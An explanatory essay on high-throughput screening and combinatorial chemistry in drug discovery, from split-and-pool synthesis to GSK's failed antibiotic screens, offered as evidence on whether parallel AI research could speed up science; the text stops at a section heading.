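# High-throughput and automated experimentation as a precedent for parallel science

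## How parallel experiments work and how to judge them

High-throughput experimentation means running very many experiments at once, usually with robots and miniaturised equipment, instead of a few at a time by hand. Since the late 1980s, drug chemists, geneticists, structural biologists and materials scientists have rebuilt parts of their work this way. Their throughput, meaning the number of experiments or samples they process per unit of time or money, rose by factors of about a hundred to about a billion. The companies and governments that paid for the machines wanted medicines, better materials and reliable findings sooner. How much faster do useful results arrive when many more experiments run at once?

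Some forecasters expect AI to compress decades of science into a few years, partly because many AI systems could work in parallel. Several laboratory sciences have already greatly increased the number of experiments they run in parallel, and their history is some of the best evidence on whether such forecasts are plausible.

### Width and depth

A laboratory with money for 500 tests can widen its search by running them all at once, or deepen it by running them one at a time and using each result to choose the next test. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) expresses the budget as *T* = *Hb*, where *T* is the total number of tests, *H* the number of rounds and *b* the number of tests in each round. The laboratory can also choose a split between these extremes, such as five rounds of 100.

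In brute-force search, researchers test a large fixed set of candidates without using earlier results to choose later ones. In iterative search, they make and test a few candidates, then use the results to design the next few. Brute force needs no theory of where the answer lies, which helps when nobody has one, but the set has to be small enough to finish. The human genome has nearly 20,000 genes, and a laboratory can switch off each of them in turn. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions* that there are also about 200 million pairs of genes and a trillion triples. A laboratory with a thousand times the capacity it needs for the single genes could test about a tenth of the pairs and fewer than one in 50,000 of the triples.

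Past that point, a person or an algorithm has to choose which candidates to test. Choosing helps only if the result of one test carries information about untested candidates, and how much it carries varies a great deal. Zhang and colleagues replayed eight published genetic screens, whose results were already known, and let algorithms pick the genes or gene combinations to "test". They counted hits, the candidates that pass the test, and compared the count with that from random picking on the same budget. In one screen, candidates resembling a hit were six times more likely than average to be hits themselves, and their method found five times as many hits as random picking. In another, the hits showed no such pattern, and the method beat random picking by 8%, while nine standard methods did slightly worse than chance on average.

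*Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some problems the best one-at-a-time search beats the best batch search by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the batch size *b* (at least as fast as *b*/log *T*, where *T* is the total number of tests). The proof uses a branching tree in which each test shows which branch to take next. A searcher who must commit to a hundred tests before seeing any result wastes most of them on branches that lead nowhere.

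Batching lost less on real chemistry data. The same study used ten drug-discovery datasets, each with more than 100,000 compounds of which under 1.5% were active, and allowed 500 tests. Its best method found 295 active compounds when it chose one at a time, 301 in batches of five, 281 in batches of 50 and 264 in batches of 100. The study's suggested explanation for the slight gain with batches of five is that batches may push the method to explore a little more. With a cruder rule, which always picks the compounds that currently look most likely to be active, the count fell from 270 to 208. If each round took a week, 500 rounds of one test would take nearly ten years, while five rounds of 100 would take five weeks and find about nine tenths as many active compounds with the best method.

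Choosing all the compounds at once, with no feedback between tests, did much worse. Across a larger group of 120 datasets, Jiang and colleagues drew about 5,000 compounds at random, fitted a statistical model to the results and tested the 500 compounds the model rated highest. Those 500 contained 189 actives on average, compared with 303 when 500 compounds were chosen one by one without the 5,000 to learn from.

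So a few rounds can capture most of the benefit of feedback. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) shows that a modest number of parallel rounds is competitive with a fully sequential search for a broad class of problems, roughly those in which each further test adds less than the one before. The choice of algorithm also matters. When Zhang and colleagues ran about 2,000 tests in 15 large rounds instead of the 120 small ones they had used earlier, their method dropped from 355 hits to 252, while a simpler method stayed at about 350.

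All of these exercises are convenient because the test is quick, it stays the same from round to round, and passing it is the goal. Much of science is a chain of different tests, where each depends on the outcome of the last and some take years. Running more experiments in parallel doesn't shorten a test that requires waiting to see whether patients live longer.

### From target to approved drug

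Drug development is the best-documented chain of this sort. Hughes, Rees and colleagues (2011) estimate in *Principles of early drug discovery* that it takes 12 to 15 years and costs more than a billion dollars.

Drug discovery begins with a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. The evidence for a target often comes from genetics. For instance, some people with mutations affecting a protein called NaV1.7 feel no pain, and others feel far too much, which makes the protein an obvious target for a painkiller. Researchers then try to validate the target. They might breed mice without the gene for the protein, or block the protein with an antibody, and see whether the disease changes.

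The next step is an assay, a standard test that measures some property of a sample, such as how strongly a compound binds the target. In high-throughput screening, robots run the assay on a library, a collection of compounds kept for testing. A screen can cover several million compounds in a few weeks, using up to 200 plastic plates a day, each with up to 1,536 tiny wells. A hit is a compound that shows the desired activity in the screen and again on retesting. In one common type of assay that Hughes and colleagues describe, fewer than 0.5% of compounds appear active when the aim is to switch a receptor on, compared with 2 to 3% when the aim is to block it. The rate for blockers is higher partly because any compound that spoils the signal looks like a blocker.

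The search up to this point is mostly brute force, but from here chemists work iteratively. They discard compounds that show up as hits in every screen, retest fresh samples at several doses, group the remaining compounds into families by structure, and make variants. A compound worth optimising is called a lead. Optimising it is difficult because improving one property can worsen another. The compound must bind tightly to its target but not to related proteins, dissolve, resist breakdown by the liver, and not harm the heart. In one project that Hughes and colleagues describe, the early compounds acted on the intended receptor but also bound a protein that helps keep the heartbeat regular, and rats absorbed them poorly by mouth. The chemists changed the structure until one compound had an oral bioavailability (the share of a swallowed dose that reaches the bloodstream) of over 40% in rats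 and about 80% in dogs. A compound that the company judges fit for human trials after further safety studies in animals is called a candidate.

Clinical trials have three phases. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, Phase I chiefly tests safety and how the body handles the drug, and Phase II tests whether the drug works. Phase III tests its effectiveness again in larger groups of patients, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then applies for approval from a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

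About 90% of the drugs that enter human trials fail. For 2014 to 2023, Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives success rates of 47% in Phase I, 28% in Phase II, 55% in Phase III and 92% at regulatory review, which multiply to an overall rate of 6.7%. Other estimates are higher. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) cites 10% as the usual benchmark, and *A Guide to In Silico Drug Design* reports an estimate of 13.8%. The estimates differ because they use different samples and methods.

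The failure rate has stayed high for decades. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, pooled 25 publications and found average failure rates of 90% in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. They attribute about 77% of failures to biology, mostly drugs that did not work or were not safe, and the rest to commercial and other causes. Several of them belong to organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, so their case against animal tests deserves some caution, but their failure rate is similar to other estimates.

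How long the stages take matters as much as the odds of success. *A Guide to In Silico Drug Design* gives averages of 31 months from making a compound to the first test in a person, and another 81 months to the application for approval. If a new technology made the laboratory stage ten times as fast, the total would fall from 112 months to 84, a saving of a quarter. The health-data company IQVIA (2026) found that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade.

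Faster laboratories could still help by sending better candidates into trials. Whether they do depends largely on the predictive validity of their tests, meaning how closely a test's ranking of candidates matches their ranking by the outcome that matters, such as benefit in patients.

### A yardstick for every case

Counting the compounds at one stage of testing can easily give a false picture of the drug industry's output. GEN's *Can Big Pharma Reverse the Trend?* (2006), a trade-press report from an industry meeting in London, gives figures from Ian Lloyd, who edited a database of drugs in development. Over ten years, the number of compounds in Phase II had doubled from 600 to 1,200, while the number in Phase III had stayed at around 400. Lloyd described the Phase II increase as a pile-up and blamed novel kinds of drug that needed longer trials. The report adds that companies were also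 dropping more compounds at that stage.

Compounds in Phase II are an intermediate output, and so are libraries, gene sequences and protein structures. The final output is what the funders were paying for. To compare fields as different as genome sequencing and materials science, it helps to ask for the same five facts each time:

1. The promise, as its backers made it at the time, with whatever numbers and dates they gave. People tend to remember a promise as closer to what happened.
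2. The gain in throughput.
3. The intermediate output, which the method produces directly.
4. The final output: medicines, materials in use, confirmed findings.
5. The step that became limiting once the experiments were cheap.

Final output is the hardest of these to measure. Scannell's OECD essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, reviews the options for medicines. Healthy years of life gained would be the most appealing measure, but nobody can calculate them precisely. Approvals are easy to count, but an FDA approval today is not equivalent to one in the 1960s, and a simple count gives a Covid vaccine that reached billions of people the same weight as a drug with a marginal benefit. Approvals per dollar of research, which fell for decades while the tools improved, is therefore a crude measure, but it is still a better guide to what patients got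 than the number of compounds screened.

### Judging too early, and crediting whatever came next

At the same London meeting, Eliot Forster, a vice-president at Pfizer, answered the cynics who had noticed that productivity fell just as the new technologies spread. He said the time to judge the technologies would be in five to ten years, when the drugs found with their help were in trials.

He had a point, and later work suggests that even ten years may be too short. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, traced the research behind 138 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014. For the 102 whose history followed a clear growth curve, the median time from the take-off of research on the target to approval was 36 years. None of them won approval before research on its target had matured, which took a median of 25 years. For cancer drugs, McNamee and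 Ledley (2017), in *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation*, found an average of 44 years for targeted and biological products. At the 36-year median, a target that biologists began studying in the late 1990s might not yield a drug until the 2030s.

Waiting this long can also excuse any failure. Both samples contain only drugs that succeeded, so they don't show how many targets will never produce one. Their timelines also begin with research on the target, but a company can apply a new screening method to a target that biologists have studied for decades. A fairer deadline for such a method is the 12 to 15 years that Hughes and colleagues give for a whole project, which ended around 2010 for screens run in the mid-1990s.

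Forster also remarked that new technology and falling productivity might have coincided only by chance. The second trap is to credit or blame a method for whatever followed it. The industry was changing in other ways at the time. Big firms had been merging, and GEN reports a study in which research productivity had dropped by almost half three years after a merger.

The same trap can also make the method look more successful than it was. From about 2010 the yearly number of new drug approvals roughly doubled, within the period Forster had named. Scannell attributes the rise to genetics rather than to the machines. Genetics had made it easier to identify patients who share a particular fault, often in rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, and laboratory models predict fairly well for those diseases. He also warns that the choice of companies can mislead. Firms attract attention after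 a success and then drift back towards the average, so a sample of famous firms will show a decline even when the industry as a whole has none.

Comparing a parallel method with the same money spent the old way guards against giving the method false credit. The replayed genetic screens include this comparison, because random picking gets the same budget as the algorithm. The drug industry of the 1990s has no such comparison, because nobody can rerun it without its robots. Crediting the robots therefore requires tracing particular medicines back to the screens that found them and asking whether chemists would have found them anyway.

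## Combinatorial chemistry in the 1990s

Screening robots need compounds to test, but around 1990 chemists still made new ones a few at a time. A traditional organic chemist could supply only 40 to 50 a year, according to *The rise, fall and revival of combinatorial chemistry* (2022), by the chemist György Dormán in *Nachrichten aus der Chemie*. The industry turned to combinatorial chemistry, in which chemists join small building blocks in every possible combination. Each round of work multiplies the number of products but only adds to the number of reactions.

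### Splitting and pooling

Combinatorial chemistry grew out of a technique for making peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. A chemist who builds a peptide in solution has to separate the product from leftover reagents after every step. In the 1960s the American chemist Bruce Merrifield fixed the first amino acid to a small resin bead. In this solid-phase synthesis, the chain grows on the bead, and the chemist rinses everything else away. Because rinsing is easy, the chemist can use a large excess of reagents, which pushes each reaction close to completion. At the end, another chemical cuts the finished chains from the beads.

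Árpád Furka, a professor in Budapest, realised in the early 1980s that he could shuffle the beads between steps. For chains of four, made from the 20 natural amino acids, his split-and-pool procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the beads into 20 equal portions and attach a different amino acid to each portion.
2. Mix all the beads and divide them into 20 portions again, so that every portion contains all 20 starting amino acids.
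3. Attach a different second amino acid to each portion. After 40 reactions in total, the beads carry all 400 possible pairs.
4. Mix, divide and attach twice more. The third round gives 8,000 chains and the fourth gives 160,000.

With *k* building blocks and *n* rounds of splitting and pooling, a chemist runs *nk* reactions and gets *k*ⁿ compounds. Four rounds with 20 amino acids therefore take 80 reactions and yield 160,000 peptides. Furka (1982) calculated that making the same peptides separately, along with the shorter ones, would take 168,400 steps. Eighty traditional steps would produce about 30 four-unit peptides. A fifth round of splitting and pooling adds 20 reactions and raises the total to 3.2 million peptides.

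Furka reacted the 20 amino acids separately rather than in one pot, because some react faster than others and would crowd out the rest. Keeping them apart lets every reaction finish, and the peptides come out in roughly equal amounts.

The product is still a mixture, so if it shows a biological effect, the chemist has to find out which peptide is responsible. Furka's solution was to set aside a little of each portion before every mixing. The 20 samples from the last round each end in a known amino acid, so testing them reveals the best final unit. The chemist attaches that unit to the 20 samples saved from the round before, tests again, and repeats this one position at a time back to the start of the chain. By Furka's formulas, a laboratory that runs ten kinds of test could make all 3.2 million five-unit peptides and trace a single active one with 180 reactions and 140 tests.

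Furka described the method in a 14-page document, which a Budapest notary certified in June 1982. He recalls in *Combinatorial Chemistry* that patenting the method seemed impossible at the time, and that a patent attorney suggested having the document notarized in case of later disputes over priority. In a conversation published in 2004, Furka and Hargittai describe the method's beginnings in the 1980s as "slow and painful".

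Wider interest came in the early 1990s. In 1991 *A new type of synthetic peptide library for identifying ligand-binding activity*, by Kit Lam and colleagues, described a shortcut for finding the active peptide. A bead goes into only one portion in each round, so all the chains on it have the same sequence. The chemist leaves the peptides on the beads, exposes millions of beads to a protein and picks out those the protein sticks to. Each of these beads carries enough of its peptide for the chemist to identify it.

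Peptides make poor oral drugs because the gut digests them. Drug companies wanted small, stable molecules instead. In 1992, Barry Bunin and Jonathan Ellman showed that solid-phase methods could produce one family of these, the benzodiazepines, which includes Valium. Specialist companies soon offered libraries of thousands of drug-like compounds.

### The promise and the money

One of those companies was Pharmacopeia of New Jersey. Down To Earth's *Taking a short cut* reports that a chemist using conventional methods could make about 50 compounds a year at $5,000 to $7,000 each, and that Pharmacopeia could raise this to 100,000 a year at no more than a few dollars each. Fifty compounds at the old price cost $250,000 to $350,000, and the same sum spread over 100,000 compounds comes to about $3 each, so the company was promising 2,000 times the output for about the same money. Scannell and colleagues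 later estimated that the number of drug-like compounds made per chemist per year actually rose about 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s, a large gain but smaller than Pharmacopeia had promised.

Ellman (1997), in *Combinatorial Chemistry and New Drugs*, told readers of Scientific American that the technique was "changing the way drugs are discovered". *Combinatorial chemistry. Facing the challenge of chemical genomics* (2001) described the focus of drug discovery as replacing the sequential approach with "the most effective parallel approach". Glaxo Wellcome had bought the combinatorial chemistry firm Affymax for $500 million in 1995, according to TimTec's *High throughput screening moves to more refined libraries*. Glaxo also kept using its old collection of hand-made molecules because they were so varied.

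There were doubts at the time too. Peter Myers titled a 1997 review *Will combinatorial chemistry deliver real medicines?* By the end of 1999, Drug Discovery Online (1999) called the industry's embrace of the technique "tentative" and reported that the bottleneck had moved from making and screening compounds to finding out how the body absorbs each one and breaks it down, whether it is toxic, and how to manufacture it in quantity. A drug researcher named Binnie later looked back on "a very seductive dream that was sold" in an article by the trade journalist Patrick McGee.

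### Why the libraries disappointed

Furka foresaw the first difficulty in a 1982 document, which predicts that testing would limit the method more than synthesis, because a mixture with too many components contains too little of each. If a chemist dissolves 160,000 peptides at a total concentration of one millimolar, each is present at about six nanomolar, while a typical first hit needs a concentration more than a hundred times higher to show any effect. A mixture may also look active because a thousand weakly active, related compounds each contribute a little, and the signal then fades as the chemist divides the mixture into smaller groups. Furka's tracing procedure works best when one compound is clearly superior, and he warned that compounds with opposing effects would complicate it. Dormán confirms that identifying the active compounds remained a serious difficulty when chemists applied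 the method to small molecules.

Purity was another problem. Nobody can purify a mixture of thousands of wanted products, so any unwanted material from the synthesis stays in the sample. If each of four reactions is 90% complete, about 66% of the material is the intended compound. Peptide chemistry does better than that, but many reactions that drug chemists use do worse, and at 70% per step only 24% is the intended compound. A sample's activity might come from a by-product that isn't in the library's records.

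A reaction suits library work only if it runs reliably with hundreds of different building blocks, and most organic reactions do not. Nachrichten aus der Chemie reports that most suppliers used the same relatively easy steps and produced similar libraries, full of near-duplicates. Natural products such as antibiotics, long a rich source of medicines, can take more than 20 operations to make, so early libraries contained little that resembled them. Buying a hundred thousand new compounds could therefore add less variety to a company's collection than one would expect from the number.

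The compounds also tended to be too big and too greasy. David Rees, who had promoted combinatorial chemistry inside large drug companies before he joined the British firm Astex, told the trade journalist Patricia Dimond that the method favoured heavier molecules that dissolve more readily in fat than in water. "It wasn't such a smart idea," he said. Astex sells a rival approach that starts from very small molecules, but Dormán, who spent years at a library supplier, makes the same complaint and adds that most of the molecules were flat. The molecules were heavy partly because each extra round, which multiplies the size of the library, also adds another piece to every molecule. Four building blocks of 150 daltons each (a hydrogen atom weighs about one dalton) make a molecule of around 550.

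In 1997 Christopher Lipinski and colleagues at Pfizer published a rule of thumb for spotting such compounds. They had looked at drugs that got far enough in development to be presumably well absorbed, and found that most stayed within four limits:

- a molecular weight of no more than 500 daltons
- a log P of no more than 5, meaning that the compound is at most 100,000 times as concentrated in an oily solvent as in water when the two are shaken together
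- no more than five hydrogen-bond donors, which are hydrogen atoms on nitrogen or oxygen that tend to hold on to water
- no more than ten hydrogen-bond acceptors, counted roughly as the nitrogen and oxygen atoms

The "rule of five" gets its name because all the limits are multiples of five. A compound that breaks two or more of them will probably pass poorly from the gut into the blood. Software can check all four from a drawing of the molecule, so chemists could discard bad designs before making them. Suppliers began to filter their libraries this way and to remove near-duplicates.

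The rule deals only with absorption, so a compound can satisfy it and still do nothing for the disease. Lipinski also exempted natural products and any molecule that the body's transport proteins carry into cells. Newman and Cragg (2020) say in *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Nearly Four Decades* that synthetic chemists often forget these exceptions. Newman and Cragg point to 12 oral drugs that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2016 with molecular weights from 531 to 894. The rule can therefore exclude some good drugs even when it improves the average library.

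### How many medicines came out

Every few years, David Newman and Gordon Cragg classify the new drugs approved worldwide since 1981 by the source of their structures. *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Last 25 Years*, their edition covering approvals through June 2006, identifies one drug that began in a combinatorial library: sorafenib (Nexavar), a cancer medicine the FDA approved in 2005. They wrote that the expected surge in productivity "has not materialized" and that approvals of new substances had hit a 24-year low of 25 in 2004.

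The edition that runs to September 2019 covers 1,881 drugs and raises the count to three. The additions are ataluren, which European regulators approved in 2014 for a muscle-wasting disease, and vemurafenib, a 2011 melanoma drug. The abstract gives the number as two, apparently because it counts vemurafenib separately. Vemurafenib came from fragment screening, in which chemists test very small molecules and build up the ones that bind, so it counts only under a loose definition of combinatorial chemistry. Newman and Cragg call one of the remaining two "a little speculative". In 2025 the European Commission declined to renew ataluren's marketing authorisation because further trials had not confirmed that it worked.

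Even sorafenib came only partly from combinatorial chemistry. Bayer and its partner Onyx first screened about 200,000 existing compounds against RAF1, a protein that passes on growth signals in many tumours. The best hit was weak. Changing one part of the molecule at a time improved it about tenfold, but then progress stalled. The chemists next made a small library of about 1,000 related compounds, varying both ends of the molecule together, and found a new lead with a combination of parts that the one-at-a-time approach had missed. Further conventional work turned that lead into sorafenib.

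Newman and Cragg's count has several weaknesses as a measure of the whole field. Both men worked on natural products at the US National Cancer Institute, and they use their surveys to argue for more natural-product research. They can count only what companies disclose, and a company need not disclose that a hit came from a purchased library. The total of 1,881 includes vaccines, biological drugs and everything approved in the 1980s, none of which could have come from a library of the 1990s, so "three out of 1,881" exaggerates the failure. The 2006 cut-off was also early, because at 12 to 15 years per project, a compound first made in 1992 would have reached patients between 2004 and 2007.

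By 2019 that last excuse no longer held, and the count had barely changed. However, it includes only drugs that combinatorial chemistry produced *de novo*, meaning from the starting structure onwards. Newman and Cragg say that chemists have used the technique "very successfully" to optimise many recently approved drugs, and that it is "without par" for improving a known structure, but they give no number for these drugs. The count is a reasonable test of what companies paid for in the 1990s, when they expected huge libraries to supply the leads, and the libraries did badly on that test. The count is weak evidence of how much the same tools helped later in the process.

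### From huge libraries to useful ones

By 2000 most library makers had abandoned mixtures for parallel synthesis, in which each compound has its own reaction vessel. Making 1,000 compounds this way takes at least 1,000 vessels, far more than split-and-pool needs, but the chemist knows what is in each one and can purify it. Suppliers developed automated purification and analysis to cope with the volume, and these became ordinary laboratory practice. In an article by the trade journalist John Otrompke, a researcher describes equipment that sets up 384 reactions at a time.

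The libraries shrank. Newman and Cragg describe a shift to focused collections of about 100 to 3,000 compounds, often modelled on natural products. One such library of just 96 compounds yielded a potent compound that worked against a drug-resistant cancer cell line. According to BioCentury's *Reinventing chemistry*, medicinal chemists at almost all discovery companies came to make 10 to 100 compounds at a time. They test each batch before designing the next. In the searches that Jiang and colleagues replayed, batches of this size kept most of the benefit of feedback.

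The tools of combinatorial chemistry fared better than its name. Publications on the subject peaked in 2002 and 2003, and Dormán recalls that the word "combinatorial" became taboo, so companies began to say "high-throughput synthesis" instead. ArQule, one of the pioneers, turned to designing its own cancer drugs. Its leading candidate, tivantinib, came from screening a library of compounds on cells and later failed in a large liver cancer trial.

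Split-and-pool returned in the 2010s with a better way to identify the active compound. In a DNA-encoded library, chemists attach a short piece of DNA with each building block, so every finished molecule carries a barcode that records how it was made. They pour the whole mixture over the target protein, wash away whatever doesn't stick, copy the remaining DNA and read the barcodes. Sydney Brenner and Richard Lerner proposed the idea in 1992, but it became practical on a large scale only when DNA sequencing became cheap. Because a laboratory can copy DNA millions of times, a trace of each compound is enough, which removes the concentration problem that Furka worried about. Dormán reports that the method has become popular for first-round screening. However, the reactions must leave the DNA intact, and the DNA can interfere with binding. The usual test detects only binding, so chemists then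 have to make each hit again without its barcode to see whether it does anything useful.

Make-on-demand catalogues go further and delay synthesis until someone places an order. The Ukrainian company Enamine lists tens of billions of molecules that it expects it can make from building blocks in stock, using reliable reactions. The multiplication that Furka worked out for beads now takes place in a database. A customer ranks the catalogue by computer, orders perhaps a few dozen of the top-ranked compounds and receives most of them within weeks.

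## High-throughput screening against single drug targets

By the late 1990s drug companies had fast-growing compound libraries and robots to test them, and the first complete bacterial genomes were giving biologists long lists of proteins to target. Executives expected the combination to shorten drug development drastically. In 2000, as Glaxo Wellcome prepared to merge with SmithKline Beecham to form GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), Glaxo's chairman, Richard Sykes, said that combinatorial chemistry could take a company from a promising target to a lead within three months. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, he added that the molecule could be "in front of regulators certainly within five years". Companies usually take more than nine years to get from making a compound to applying for approval.

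### From plate to confirmed hit

Suppose the target is an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and the company wants a compound that blocks it. Biologists first make a large amount of the enzyme and look for a version of its reaction that a machine can measure. They might attach a dye that glows once the enzyme cuts it loose, so the mixture stays dark if a compound blocks the enzyme. Then they shrink the reaction to a few millionths of a litre, small enough to fit in one of the 1,536 wells on a roughly hand-sized plate.

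A common layout reserves four of the plate's 48 columns for controls. Half of the control wells contain the enzyme and no compound, and the other half contain the enzyme and a known inhibitor that shuts it down. Each of the remaining 1,408 wells receives a tiny drop of one compound from the library. A million compounds fill about 710 plates, and robots that handle 200 plates a day can screen them in four days.

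The controls show whether the readings on a plate are good enough to use. Ji-Hu Zhang, Thomas Chung and Kevin Oldenburg proposed the standard quality score, called Z-prime, in 1999:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₁ + σ₂) / |μ₁ − μ₂|

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average readings of the two sets of control wells, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, which measure how much the readings scatter. If the uninhibited wells average 1,000 units of light with a standard deviation of 50, and the inhibited wells average 100 with a standard deviation of 25, then Z′ = 1 − 3 × (50 + 25)/(1,000 − 100) = 0.75. A score of 1 means the readings don't scatter. At 0, the bands three standard deviations either side of each average just touch. Laboratories usually want a score of at least 0.5.

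Z-prime measures how cleanly an assay separates its positive and negative controls, so an assay can score 0.9 even if its target protein plays no part in the disease.

Next, the screeners set a threshold. One convention counts a compound as active if its reading is at least three standard deviations below the uninhibited average, which in the example means 850 or lower. If the scatter follows a bell curve, about 1,350 in every million inactive compounds (0.13%) will cross the threshold by chance. A looser threshold catches more weakly active compounds but also produces more false positives.

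The first pass usually tests each compound once, at a single concentration. Cambridge MedChem Consulting's *Hit Identification* recommends that chemists then repeat the test under the same conditions and measure a dose-response curve, which gives the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity. They should also run a second assay that uses a different technology, and another in cells. They should check whether close relatives of the compound are active, because a real effect usually gets stronger or weaker as the structure changes. Finally, they should test a fresh, pure sample to confirm the effect.

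### Why most first-pass hits are false

Active compounds are so rare that even an accurate test returns mostly false hits. If a library of a million compounds contains 100 true actives, a test that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will return 80 real hits and about 5,000 false ones.

| Library | Compounds wrongly flagged | Real hits | False hits | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
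| 1 million | 0.5% | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 10 million, with 1,000 actives | 0.5% | 800 | 50,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 million | 0.05% | 80 | 500 | 14% |

A team that can follow up only 500 hits, and picks them at random, should expect about eight real ones from either of the first two screens and 69 from the third. When follow-up time is the limit, a test with a lower false-positive rate therefore helps far more than a library ten times larger.

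Retesting removes most false hits caused by random noise. If all the false hits were of this kind, a second test with the same error rates would leave 64 real hits and only 25 false ones. But many false hits recur in every test, because the compound changes the reading without acting on the target in any useful way. Some greasy compounds clump into tiny particles that trap the enzyme. Others react chemically with almost any protein. A coloured compound can absorb the light from the dye, and a fluorescent one can add light. According to a journal editorial quoted by Cambridge MedChem Consulting, artefacts can make up 80 to 100% of initial hits when a laboratory leaves out the proper controls.

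The same problem compounds show up as active in one screen after another. In *Badapple*, Yang, Ursu and colleagues (2016) examined results from a US National Institutes of Health programme that began in 2005 and ran about 2,500 assays on more than 400,000 compounds at ten academic centres. They grouped the compounds by scaffold, the core structure shared by a family of molecules. Only 1.4% of the scaffolds accounted for half of all the active results.

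Software by Yang and colleagues scores each scaffold by multiplying three fractions: the share of its compounds that were active, the share of assays in which any of them was active, and the share of individual samples that were active. It adds the typical number of tests to each denominator so that a scaffold doesn't score high on little evidence, such as two hits in two tries. Some high-scoring scaffolds do bind many proteins, and a fluorescent compound may be usable in an assay that doesn't measure light. Even so, Yang and colleagues, who include Christopher Lipinski, of the rule of five, think frequent hitters are likely to be costly false leads, whatever the cause. They conclude that higher throughput alone was not enough to improve productivity.

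### GlaxoSmithKline's search for antibiotics

GSK is one of the few companies that have published the results of their failed screens. In 2007, David Payne and three colleagues described the company's search for new antibiotics between 1995 and 2001. GSK planned to use bacterial genomes to find genes that many harmful species share and people lack, then look for compounds that block the proteins those genes encode.

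*Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases* (Hopkins, Bickerton and colleagues, 2011) summarises GSK's search for new antibiotics. The company studied more than 300 genes over seven years and showed that bacteria cannot live without 160 of them. It ran 70 high-throughput screens against its compound collection, of which 16 produced hits and five produced leads. Two of the leads acted on enzymes that build fatty acids for the bacterial membrane, two on enzymes that prepare amino acids for making proteins, and one on an enzyme that trims newly made proteins. By the time the results came out, GSK was pursuing only one of the five. In a talk included in the National Research Council's *Technological Challenges in Antibiotic Discovery and Development* (2014), Karen Shaw of Cubist Pharmaceuticals said that none had progressed to human trials.

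GSK was not unusually unlucky or incompetent. Slides by its research chief, Patrick Vallance, published by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2014), show that Pfizer got four leads from 62 antibacterial screens, a success rate of 6.5% against GSK's 7%. The slides give an industry average of 80% across all kinds of disease. That may be generous, since other estimates are nearer half, but antibacterial screens did far worse than either figure.

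Many of the compounds blocked the purified enzyme but left the living bacterium unharmed. A compound meets its target directly in a test tube, but in a bacterium it first has to get inside and stay there. Gram-negative bacteria, a large group that includes *E. coli*, have two membranes and are the hardest to enter. Shaw explained that charged, water-soluble molecules can slip through pores in the outer membrane, but crossing the inner one takes an uncharged, greasier molecule. Fluoroquinolones, a successful family of antibiotics, cross both membranes because they change their charge on the way. Pumps in the membranes expel many other compounds. *A High-Throughput Screen Identifies a New Natural Product with Broad-Spectrum Antibacterial Activity* adds that bacteria can also inactivate a compound that gets inside. Chemists often could not fix these problems afterwards. The lesson from GSK,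 according to *Identification of Small Molecule Inhibitors of Staphylococcus aureus RnpA*, is that even potent enzyme inhibitors often cannot cross the cell wall, and chemists cannot always redesign them to do so.

Conversely, a compound that did kill bacteria might do so by some means other than acting on its intended target. Shaw said that the cause was often general toxicity, even in compounds that chemists had spent time optimising against an enzyme. Making such a compound better at killing bacteria could simply make it more toxic in general.

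The libraries were also poorly suited to finding antibiotics. Companies had filled them with compounds meant for other diseases, which largely followed Lipinski's rules, and most antibiotics break those rules. The review *Antibacterial Discovery* calls the belief that the collections contained antibiotic-like material the "fatal assumption" of these screens. *Discovery research* agrees that the libraries were biased against antibiotics, and blames companies for concentrating on whether a molecule binds its target while neglecting entry into the bacterial cell, efflux pumps and resistance.

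Hopkins and colleagues argue that the choice of targets was wrong too. They estimate that drug-like compounds can act on about 15% of an organism's proteins and that about 19% of its genes are individually essential. If the two properties are unrelated, fewer than 3% of proteins have both. GSK had invested heavily in proving that its targets were essential before it knew whether a small molecule could block them.

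Looking for single essential genes also ruled out some of the best targets. Penicillin and its relatives work by blocking several related proteins at once, and a bacterium can survive the loss of many of these proteins individually. A search that deletes one gene at a time would therefore miss those proteins. A single mutation is also less likely to make a bacterium resistant to an antibiotic that hits several proteins. *Antibacterial discovery*, a talk by one of Payne's co-authors, was subtitled "It's not about the target" (Pompliano, 2007).

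The obvious remedy was to screen on whole bacteria, so that every hit would be a compound that can get into the cell. But this brings back the problem of general poisons. Shaw's group tested 22,000 samples from marine organisms, and about 7% (roughly 1,500) stopped bacteria from growing. One test eliminated 80% of those as nonspecific, and other quick checks removed half of the rest. Only a very few compounds were worth pursuing.

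A more recent attempt did worse. In *48,015 → 0*, Bradford (2024) reports with John Rex that the non-profit antibiotic developer GARDP screened 48,015 compounds against two highly resistant Gram-negative species. Most of the compounds had passed a filter for properties that help a molecule enter such bacteria and stay there. The screen produced two confirmed hits and no leads. Bradford also cites a review of antibiotics approved since 2000, which found that only one, the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline, came from a screen.

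GSK eventually got an antibiotic, gepotidacin, from a different kind of screening. Drug Hunter's *molecules of the month* traces it to an "unbiased antibacterial screen" followed by optimisation, so the chemists started with a compound that killed bacteria instead of with a chosen enzyme. According to *Gyrase and Topoisomerase IV as Antibacterial Targets for Gepotidacin and Zoliflodacin* (2026), the FDA approved gepotidacin in March 2025 for urinary tract infections and in December 2025 for gonorrhoea. It belongs to the first new class of antibiotics for those urinary infections in nearly three decades. In at least some species it blocks two enzymes about equally well, so a bacterium needs mutations in both to become resistant. Fluoroquinolones act on the same two enzymes, which were found without a genome search.

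### Counting first-in-class drugs
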